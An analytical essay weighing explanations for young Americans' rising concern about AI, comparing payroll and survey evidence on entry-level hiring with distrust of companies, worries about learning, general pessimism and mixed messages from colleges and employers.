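His idea also helps explain why anger rose in Gallup's survey of Gen Z while anxiety held steady. If young people had mainly become more afraid for their futures, anxiety should have risen too. Anger is a more natural response for people who feel unfairly treated, such as a graduate who believes that employers have given her first job to a chatbot. But it would be just as natural for people who think AI companies are forcing an unwanted product on them, so the rise in anger does not show that jobs are the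 cause.

The contrast with mid-career workers is harder to support. In Quinnipiac's poll, employed millennials were if anything more worried about their own jobs than employed Gen Z. A survey by Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, suggests the opposite, according to CBS News' *Younger workers are more scared of AI than older employees, survey finds* (2026). The results may differ partly because of the questions asked, since being scared of AI is broader than expecting to lose a job to it.

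Hrynowski's account may also be compatible with Quinnipiac's result if AI is hurting people who don't yet have a job. Fortune (2026) argues that employers who adopt AI are mostly freezing junior hiring, not firing people. Employed people, including young ones, could then feel safe while applicants found fewer openings. Hrynowski told Boston 25 News that young people's distrust of AI may also have to do with what they have learned about the harm done by social media.

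### Which came first, the job fears or the dislike of AI?

Young Americans became more pessimistic about finding work at about the time their concern about AI began rising again. Gallup found that 43% of people aged 15 to 34 thought it was a good time to find a job, compared with 64% of those aged 55 and over. Entrepreneur's *Young Americans Think It's a Terrible Time to Find a Job* reports that the younger group's figure fell 27 points between 2023 and 2025, while the older group's barely changed. According to Fortune (2026), another Gallup survey found that pessimism about job prospects emerged at the end of 2024.

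This general gloom fits the age split better than answers to Pew's question about AI and jobs do, because older people hardly shared it. It was also present before June 2025, when expectations of job losses from AI were not yet rising among the public as a whole. One plausible sequence is that young people first struggled to find work and then blamed AI. Cyrus Beschloss of Generation Lab made a similar point about AI to Axios, saying that "it's easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause".

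In Generation Lab's poll of 18-to-34-year-olds, 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. Only 3% said it had happened to them, and the other 24% knew someone. Dozens of friends and former colleagues can know about the same layoff, so the 24% figure doesn't measure how many jobs were lost, but it does show how a fear can spread well beyond the people directly affected. Young people who believe AI is the reason they can't find work can also turn against it, whether or not they are right.

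Dislike of AI could also lead to fears about jobs. Someone who dislikes AI because of cheating at school or fake videos will more readily believe that it destroys jobs too. Young adults' answers to Gallup became more negative on several subjects at once between 2025 and 2026, as we would expect if a general dislike were affecting all of them. For instance, the share with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%. Lost jobs could be one reason for that distrust, but people could also feel it without thinking about their own careers.

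## Is AI reducing work for young people?

Employment of people in their early twenties has lagged in AI-exposed occupations, which are those with many tasks that AI software could do or assist, whether or not employers use it. The best-known evidence comes from the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that in June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in these occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI has caused.

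### How the Stanford study compares young workers

The data come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, whose clients employ over 26 million people. The economists follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Because the firms stay the same, the employment figures don't change when ADP gains or loses clients.

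The economists rank occupations by how easily a language model could automate their tasks, using ratings produced with OpenAI's GPT-4. They sort the occupations into five groups and compare the two most exposed with the other three. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results every month, puts software developers and customer service representatives in the most exposed group and home health aides in one of the two least exposed. The groups contain similar numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, about 57% of the 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample worked in the two most exposed groups.

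From then until June 2026, employment of people that age fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Of the 210 jobs missing from the more exposed occupations in this example, only 110 existed in 2022 and have since disappeared. The other 100 were never added, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Growth in less exposed occupations also offset most of the decline, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%.

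Press accounts give different figures for the gap because the economists changed their method. They originally reported a 13% decline, using data to July 2025. An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised this to 16%, using data to September. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. The 19% comes from the simpler comparison above, which would have given 15% in July 2025. By that simpler measure, the gap widened by 4 points in eleven months, rather than the 6 points between the originally reported 13% and the 19%.

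### Fewer hires, not more layoffs

The Stanford economists find that the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than letting more go. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. That rate should have risen if employers were replacing their young staff with AI.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The economists suggest that AI is better at reproducing what people learn from textbooks than what they learn on the job, which would put beginners at a disadvantage. They also find no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

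How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. The economists used data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, on whether people hand tasks over to Claude entirely or work through them with its help. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but showed no such pattern where they mostly work with the chatbot. This is some of the best evidence that AI is a cause, because a general slump in office work would not obviously affect the two groups of occupations differently.

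### How reliable is the 19% figure?

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe their results as descriptive and say they do not estimate what AI caused. They draw attention to three problems.

Education is the most serious confounding factor. Occupations more exposed to AI employ many more graduates, so comparing them with less exposed ones partly means comparing office jobs with manual and care work. In a separate calculation, the economists found that young workers' employment had grown by 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. In a second sample of firms, the same adjustment reduced the difference from 19 points to 6.

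It is hard to say which figure is better. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic, adjusting for education correctly removes its effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The economists found a gap even among occupations that employ few graduates, so education cannot be the whole explanation.

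The second problem is that the two kinds of occupation were already diverging before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs boomed relative to the least exposed, then fell back. The relative decline from the mid-2020 peak was about 30 points. About 13 of those points only reversed the boom, which was over by November 2022. The remaining 17 took exposed jobs below their relative level in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal after the pandemic doesn't explain that further decline.

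Finally, the gap is much larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which could be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of that difference. ADP's clients also tend to be larger firms, so young people they no longer hire may be finding similar jobs at smaller ones.

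Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in their August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the calculation. The direction of the result has held up better than its size.

### Sløk's case that AI has cost no jobs

Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, also looked at ADP data and reached a much more reassuring conclusion. *Zero Evidence of AI-Related Job Losses* (Sløk, 2026) points out that total employment was holding up and argues that spending on AI was creating work. According to *Apollo chief economist says there’s ‘zero evidence’ AI is killing jobs* (Burleigh, 2026), Sløk sees this as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper increases demand so much that people use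 more of it. For example, if AI lets a law firm draft contracts at half the price, clients may order so many more that the firm needs extra lawyers.

Sløk has since added other evidence. Apollo's *Where Is the AI Jobs Crisis?* argues that such a crisis should have made job openings collapse and unemployment climb, but the opposite was happening. In September, Sløk's *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026) cited a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey of firms. Among those using AI, 34% of service companies and 22% of manufacturers were retraining staff, while 4% and 0%, respectively, reported layoffs.

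Sløk and the Stanford economists agree about total employment, but that figure would barely reflect a problem confined to young workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up about 7% of the sample in November 2022, and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations. If 21 of every 100 such jobs are missing, the loss to total employment is 0.07 × 0.57 × 0.21, or slightly under 1%, spread over more than three years in which the total grew by 6%. Layoff figures would not show the problem either, because a firm can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone.

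Sløk believes AI is holding down wages in exposed occupations instead of reducing employment. The Stanford economists find nearly the reverse for young people, with a large gap in employment and little difference in base pay, though their pay data leave out bonuses and shares. Sløk's evidence is a good argument against the idea that AI is already causing mass unemployment, but it is little help in judging whether a 23-year-old will find it harder to get a first office job.

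### Remote work, interest rates and a weak job market

In its report on Pew's findings, Axios mentions two other possible reasons for weak hiring of young office workers: remote work, and employers who are less inclined to train beginners. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) links the two. It argues that new employees are harder to teach from a distance, so firms with scattered teams prefer people who already know the job.

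In one study, economists found that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while it fell slightly among older graduates. The rise was concentrated in jobs that people can do from home, and the economists estimate that remote work explains 64% of it. At one large company they studied, managers hired fewer inexperienced people while the offices were closed and went back to hiring them after reopening, except on teams still spread across different places.

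This explanation fits the fact that youth unemployment rose before many firms used generative AI. However, jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler's study of hiring in four countries, which found a correlation of 0.7 between the two characteristics. Lambert and Schindler concluded that remote work explained the fall in entry-level hiring better than AI did. When the Stanford economists repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They also found a gap in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which remote work alone would not produce.

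Rising interest rates are another possible cause. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, and hiring often slows when borrowing becomes expensive. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, make this case in *The Trouble with Timing* (2026). They point out that almost half of the decline in the Stanford data had happened by June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Few companies could have reorganised their work around it so quickly.

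That is a strong objection to blaming AI for the early part of the decline, and the Stanford lab largely accepts it. With the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab attributes the earlier drop mostly to other causes. Interest rates explain the later part less well, because the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also leaves the 18-point difference unchanged, although the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and may not capture office work well.

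Young people would also struggle whenever firms hire little, because many have no job to keep. St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of their difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to a general fall in job openings. Higher Ed Dive reports that the same researchers linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. In that account, employers are asking beginners for skills they lack rather than giving their work to AI.

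### What other data show

Government records broadly support the Stanford finding. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used records that link employers to employees and sorted industries in each state by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. But hiring dropped almost immediately after the release, which raises the same doubt about whether AI could have affected it so quickly.

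A similar pattern has appeared in France. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while total employment has not differed much between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. So the pattern is not limited to ADP's clients or the American job market, though remote work could also help explain it, since it spread in many countries at once.

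The latest national unemployment figures are less worrying. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined graduates aged 22 to 25 in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. It compared June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, because new graduates always push unemployment up at that time of year. It found no jump in unemployment in 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion.

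Both results can be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a warehouse is missing from the Stanford count of exposed jobs without being unemployed. That would fit with the growth the Stanford economists found in less exposed occupations. The national survey may also have too few recent graduates to detect a modest rise in unemployment. But Fairlie and Wu's findings make it unlikely that graduates' chances of finding any work have suddenly collapsed.

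### Do young people overestimate job losses?

In Axios's Generation Lab poll, 27% of 18-to-34-year-olds said that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Axios comments that the actual share of jobs lost to AI appears to be smaller. The 27% could still be accurate, since several people can know of the same lost job.

In another survey from the same week, YouGov asked 1,250 American workers of all ages whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 3% said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three times as many said they had gained a promotion or advancement related to AI. If 3% of people have lost a job this way, someone who knows the work histories of ten randomly chosen people has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of knowing at least one case. Most young adults know more than ten people's work histories, so on these figures we might have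 expected more than 27% to know of a case.

The 3% may be too high. It would amount to several million people nationally, but Burleigh reports that companies linked only about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the layoffs in the count she cites. The difference may be because many employers didn't mention AI, or because many workers blame it for layoffs that had other causes. Employers can mislead workers about why they were laid off. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

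Neither survey included a question about the problem that appears in the payroll data. If a firm stops recruiting juniors, an applicant hasn't lost a job and will probably never find out why nobody replied. Young people may therefore overestimate how many workers AI has displaced and still be right that starting a career has become harder. In the Generation Lab poll, 78% of respondents said it would be very or somewhat difficult to find a job.

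### Does the timing match the rise in concern?

Weak hiring is a poor explanation for why young adults' concern first jumped in 2023. The payroll gap had begun to appear by then, but mostly for reasons other than AI, and concern rose just as sharply among people who were long retired.

The decline in young people's hiring fits the later rise in concern better. Between August 2024 and June 2026, young adults' concern rose by 16 points while the gap in exposed occupations continued to widen. Hiring worsened before opinion did, as we would expect if worse hiring led to more concern. But many things got steadily worse for young Americans in those years, and with only three Pew surveys in the period, almost any of them would appear to match the rise in concern.

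The number of young people directly affected is also too small to explain most of the rise in concern since 2024. In the Stanford sample, about 12 jobs are missing for every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 (57% work in exposed occupations, multiplied by a 21% shortfall in those occupations). That age range covers a third of Pew's 18-to-29 group. Even if the whole country looked like ADP's clients and everyone aged 22 to 25 worked, the shortfall would equal about 4% of young adults. More than 4% will have had an application rejected at some point, but some of them were already concerned about AI and so don't add to the rise. Personal experience of missing out on work could explain perhaps a quarter of it.

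Hiring can explain much more only if the fear also spread, through friends or alarming news, to people the problem had not affected. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Pew's survey that year began on June 9. The first version of the Stanford study came out in August 2025, between Pew's last two surveys. The dates alone cannot show whether young adults were reacting to the job market or to what they had read about it.

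## What besides jobs could explain it?

Researchers, pollsters and students have offered four other explanations: young adults think AI harms learning and creativity, they distrust the companies using it, they are gloomy in general, and colleges and employers give them contradictory messages about AI. A cause of the rise in concern since 2024 should have grown over that period, and more among young adults than among older people.

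Distrust of business fits best, because it grew much faster among young adults in a year when their concern about AI rose by 8 points. Surveys on harm to learning show changes among young people but don't compare them with older adults. The evidence for general gloom is patchier, and the idea of mixed messages rests mostly on what a few graduates told reporters.

### Harm to learning and creativity

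Gallup suggests that Gen Z's growing scepticism may be related to worries about what AI does to work and learning. In early 2026, 80% of 14-to-29-year-olds told Gallup that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster was likely to make learning more difficult in the future (34% said "very likely" and 46% "somewhat likely"). A student who has a chatbot write her essays, for example, may finish sooner but never learn to build an argument.

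The 80% comes from a single year, so it cannot show whether the worry has grown. More than half of that 80% chose the milder answer, and the wording of the question may have made people think of shortcuts. Other questions are more useful because Gallup asked them in both 2025 and 2026. The 2025 figures come from Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28.

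| Share of Gen Z who think AI | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can help them work faster | 66% | 56% |
| Can help them learn faster | 53% | 46% |
| Will hurt their ability to come up with new ideas | 36% | 38% |
| Will hurt their ability to think carefully about information | 49% | 42% |

Belief in the benefits of AI fell, but belief in the harm hardly grew. Gallup found no significant change in worries about critical thinking, and the figure was, if anything, lower in 2026. This looks more like disappointment than growing fear, which fits the same survey's finding that excitement fell while anxiety held steady. Disappointment alone can still raise the share of people Pew counts as concerned.

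Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, found growing worry about AI's effect on critical thinking. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) reports that the share of students who thought using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% between February and December 2025. The share using AI for homework also rose, to 62%, so students were not avoiding AI despite this concern.

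RAND's trend is clearest among people too young for Pew's surveys. Education Week (2026) reports that the share rose by 20 points among middle school students, to 68%, and by 10 points among high school students, to 65%. Among college students, it was 70% in December. RAND and Gallup may also have measured different things, since RAND asked students about schoolwork, while Gallup asked a group that included working adults about their own lives. A 26-year-old may think chatbots are bad for schoolwork without believing that they have weakened her own thinking.

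Pew has compared young adults with older people, but only at one point in time. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of young adults thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 58% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Among people aged 65 and over, the figures were 42% and 40%, partly because more of them were unsure. From the national figures and each group's share of the population, we can estimate about 55% and 51% for people aged 30 to 64. Young adults were the most pessimistic group, but by only 6 or 7 points over the middle-aged.

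In that same survey, however, young adults were 9 points less likely than the oldest group to be more concerned than excited about AI, so a group can expect more harm to creativity and relationships and still be less concerned overall. Young adults may also have held these beliefs for years. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren't Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* (2025) reports a later survey in which majorities of Americans again took a negative view of both effects, but figures for all adults don't show whether young adults' views had changed.

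In February 2026, Pew asked people about their own creativity. The first two columns below come from Gottfried and colleagues and cover everyone in the age group, including people who don't use chatbots. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Age group | Chatbots help my creativity | Chatbots hurt my creativity | Share of users who say "hurt" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 25% | 20% | 30% |
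| 30–49 | 27% | 14% | 23% |
| 50–64 | 20% | 7% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 2% | 9% |

Young adults are about evenly split on whether chatbots help or hurt their creativity, while every older group leans towards "help". The share of users who see harm falls steadily with age, which fits this explanation, but only 20% of young adults say chatbots hurt their creativity. To account for the whole 16-point rise in concern since 2024, four in five of those people would have to have become concerned since then because of this harm. Young adults' answers about their own relationships differ little from older people's, even though young adults are more pessimistic about relationships in general. One in five young adults has used chatbots for emotional support or advice, a larger share than in any older group.

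In June 2025, Pew asked roughly half of the respondents who rated the risks of AI for society as high to explain why in their own words. Pew Research Center (2025) reports that 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, while 9% mentioned job loss. In 2021, when Pew asked concerned people for their main reason, job loss came first. The two questions differ, and the answers come from people of all ages, but they make it harder to assume that people are mainly thinking of jobs.

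Most of the 27% said AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Only 1% of those who explained a high rating mentioned creativity, and 2% mentioned the loss of social connection. Many people agree that AI threatens these things when a pollster asks, but few raise them unprompted. Fear of thinking less is therefore a more plausible cause of concern than fear of becoming less creative.

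### Distrust of companies

Axios sees "suspicion, mistrust and fatalism" in young people's views of AI, and Gallup has measured the mistrust. From 2025 to 2026, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. If each survey included 400 young adults, the margin of error for a change would be about 7 points, or slightly more after weighting, so both changes are probably not just sampling error.

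Older people's trust in businesses changed much less. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell from 31% to 27%, which implies a fall from about 31% to 29% among people aged 30 and over. Young adults trusted businesses about as much as everyone else in 2025, but clearly less a year later.

Suppose, making the same generous assumption as for job fears, that the concerned share is 40 points higher among people with no trust at all than among everyone else. The 12-point rise in the share of young adults with no trust would then add about 5 points (0.12 × 40) to their concerned share, out of the 8-point rise Pew found between 2025 and 2026. Job fears could also explain about 5 points, but out of a 16-point rise over two years.

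Distrust of business could be a result of disliking AI rather than a cause of it, since Gallup's question is about using AI responsibly. A question about trust in business that didn't mention AI would help to separate distrust of business from dislike of AI. Gallup's figures for young adults also cover only the second of the two 8-point rises.

When Pew asked people in 2025 why they rated AI's risks as high, only 2% named technology companies. About 9% mentioned distrust of AI or of the companies, but most of them said that AI itself was unproven. That survey covered all ages, though, and Pew conducted it before most of the fall in young adults' trust.

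Gallup's Zach Hrynowski has linked young people's distrust of AI to what they have learned about the harm done by social media. People now in their twenties grew up with those platforms and may be slower to believe similar promises about AI. This could explain why they trust AI less than their parents do. It explains the timing less well, because they already knew about social media's harms in 2024, when their concern about AI was much lower.

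More recently, experience at work may have mattered. In Gallup's survey of Gen Z, the share of workers who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits rose from 37% in 2025 to 48% in 2026, while the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 20% to 15%. Asked about trust, 69% said they would trust work done without AI more, and 28% said they would trust work done with its help more. Some of these workers may distrust their employers' motives, and others may have seen AI make mistakes.

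### Pessimism about everything

Young people's distrust extends well beyond business. In Harvard IOP's spring 2026 poll, only 15% of 18-to-29-year-olds trusted the federal government to do the right thing all or most of the time, and 16% trusted Congress. Cyrus Beschloss of Generation Lab sees young people's view of AI as part of a wider mood and describes them as "thumbs-down on everything". In his company's poll of 18-to-34-year-olds for Axios, 66% disapproved of the president's performance and 48% rated the economy poor. When asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, 36% chose neither, the most common answer.

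The Harvard poll, which surveyed 2,018 people between March 26 and April 3, had similar results. Only 13% thought the country was heading in the right direction, 59% thought it was on the wrong track, and 69% were more fearful than hopeful about its future. Asked about their household's finances, 10% said it was struggling to make ends meet and 35% said it was getting by with limited financial security, a combined 45%, while 52% said it was comfortable or better off.

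These figures show that young people were gloomy in spring 2026, but gloom can explain the rise in concern about AI only if it deepened after 2024. Some evidence suggests it did. In August 2025, the Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Divide* (2025) reported that Gen Z's ratings of their own lives had fallen to their lowest level in three years. It classed 45% as "thriving", which Gallup defines as rating one's present life positively and expecting to do so in five years. The decline overlaps with the first 8-point rise in young adults' concern.

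Other results fit less well. Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research* reports that Gen Z was still generally optimistic about the future in 2026, though less confident of being prepared for it. Young people may be hopeful about their own lives while despairing about the country. Similarly, more of them expect AI to harm society than expect it to harm them personally.

Gallup's survey of Gen Z suggests that young people have changed their minds about particular things, such as how useful AI is and how responsibly businesses will use it, rather than becoming more pessimistic in general. General pessimism should have made most of their answers about AI more negative, but some answers did not change that way. Anxiety held steady, worries about critical thinking did not grow, and the share of school students who expected to know how to use AI in daily life after graduating rose by 12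 points, to 56%.

AI also seems to be a small part of what makes young people gloomy about the country. When Harvard asked them to name, in their own words, the national issue that concerned them most, 28% named an economic issue and 17% named war or the military. AI is not in the list of answers, which includes topics named by as few as 1%. Young adults could be judging AI more harshly because they are unhappy about the economy and politics, without thinking much about AI.

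The comparison with older people is the hardest part to test. Harvard surveys only people under 30, so its figures can't be used to check whether Americans in their fifties became gloomier too. If they did, general pessimism would not easily explain why Pew found their concern about AI falling.

### Mixed messages from colleges and employers

At several graduation ceremonies in May 2026, students booed speakers who talked up AI. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) dates the first incident to May 8, when Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, told graduates of the University of Central Florida that AI was "the next industrial revolution". The graduates cheered when she added that AI had played no part in their lives only a few years earlier. The next day, students at Middle Tennessee State University booed the record executive Scott Borchetta, who told them to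 "deal with it".

The best-known case was on May 15 at the University of Arizona, where Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, addressed about 10,000 graduates. The university had billed him as a "leading architect in the era of Artificial Intelligence" (University of Arizona, 2026). Students jeered repeatedly as he said AI would touch every profession and classroom. Schmidt said he understood their fear that "the jobs are evaporating", and told them they could shape how AI developed.

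Some graduates objected to being told to embrace a technology that their colleges had told them not to use. Olivia Malone, a 22-year-old Arizona graduate, said that students were "discouraged from using it and penalized for using it" (Hollingsworth and Gecker, *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*, 2026). Sami Wargo booed a speaker on AI from the software company Adobe at Marquette University in Milwaukee, where students had petitioned for someone else. Most of her classes had banned her from using AI, but many of the roughly 30 jobs she had applied for without success required applicants to "collaborate with AI", a phrase she said she didn't understand.

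The complaint is easy to understand, but two graduates are too few to show how common it is. The booing also had other causes. Malone said people around her were shouting about the "Epstein files", records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in which Schmidt's name appears. Hollingsworth and Gecker note that appearing in them does not imply wrongdoing. A few hundred people can also make a stadium sound hostile, and reporters have little reason to cover a ceremony where a speaker mentions AI and nobody reacts.

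The protests came too late to explain most of the rise in concern. By June 2025, the share of young adults who were concerned had risen 8 points since 2024. News of the booing could have influenced answers to Pew's next survey, which began about five weeks after Schmidt's speech, but McClain and Park mention such headlines only as a sign of young people's scepticism. College rules directly affect only a minority of young adults. In Harvard IOP's spring poll, 20% of young adults were at a four-year college and 58% were not enrolled anywhere, though some of them had recently graduated.

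Surveys show that rules on AI were often missing or unclear. In 2025, about half of school students told Gallup that their school had such rules, and 47% had wanted to use AI for schoolwork but didn't know whether they were allowed to. Among Gen Z workers, 55% said their employer had no rules on AI.

Schools then became clearer about AI use and more permissive. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of school students who said their school had AI rules rose from 51% to 74%. Among those students, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. Together, these figures imply that the share of all school students with explicit permission rose from about 28% to 48%. If confusion or bans were the main reason for disliking AI, we might expect feelings to have improved. Instead, excitement fell and anger rose across Gen Z. The comparison is imperfect because the rules apply only to school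 students, while the figures on feelings include people up to age 29, many of whom had left school before these changes.

Hrynowski offers a different version of this explanation in Walsh's *Frustration, Skepticism* (2026). He points out that young people are not using AI more often than a year ago, but their schools and workplaces are adopting it, so students may feel they have to learn something that makes them nervous or angry. He also says that students become less anxious and angry when a trusted adult, such as a teacher, shows them a good way to use AI. The guidance could cause this, or students who already like AI may be more willing to ask for help with it.

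A year before the protests, young adults were the age group least likely to feel that they had little say over AI, which is not what we would expect if they resented having it pushed on them. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 42% of young adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, compared with 74% of people aged 65 and over. Young adults were also the age group most comfortable with the amount of control they had, though only 29% said they were comfortable. This may have changed as more employers adopted AI, but Pew would have to repeat the question to find out.

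### How these could add to job fears

Pew's question asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone can become "more concerned than excited" either by growing more concerned or by growing less excited. In 2024, a student who expected AI to destroy jobs but also thought it would help her learn might have said she was equally concerned and excited. If she has since decided that it doesn't help her learn, she may now be more concerned than excited, even though her fears about jobs haven't changed. This could partly explain why young adults' concern rose by more than the change in their job expectations would suggest.

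Beliefs about learning can also make job fears worse. A student who thinks chatbots have weakened her skills has more reason to worry that an employer will prefer the chatbot. If her college banned AI, she may worry instead about losing out to applicants who know how to use it. Wargo describes an unsuccessful job search and also complains about her classes, so her account fits both explanations.

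Distrust affects what people expect employers to do with AI. Two graduates may both believe that AI can do half the work of a junior accountant. If one trusts firms to give beginners more interesting work and the other assumes they will hire fewer beginners, only the second has much reason to be afraid. Concern about jobs can also cause distrust, since a graduate who thinks a firm rejected her because of AI is unlikely to trust businesses to use it responsibly.

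We can't add these effects together, because the same people may hold several of these views. On the generous assumptions used here, job fears and distrust could each account for about 5 points of the 16-point rise since 2024. Together they could account for between about 5 points, if they changed the same people's minds, and about 10, if they changed different people's minds. The total could be higher if people who both fear for jobs and distrust employers are much more concerned than either belief alone would make them. Gallup asks about jobs and trust in the same survey, so it could check how many young adults hold both views and whether those who do are especially likely to think AI does more harm than good.
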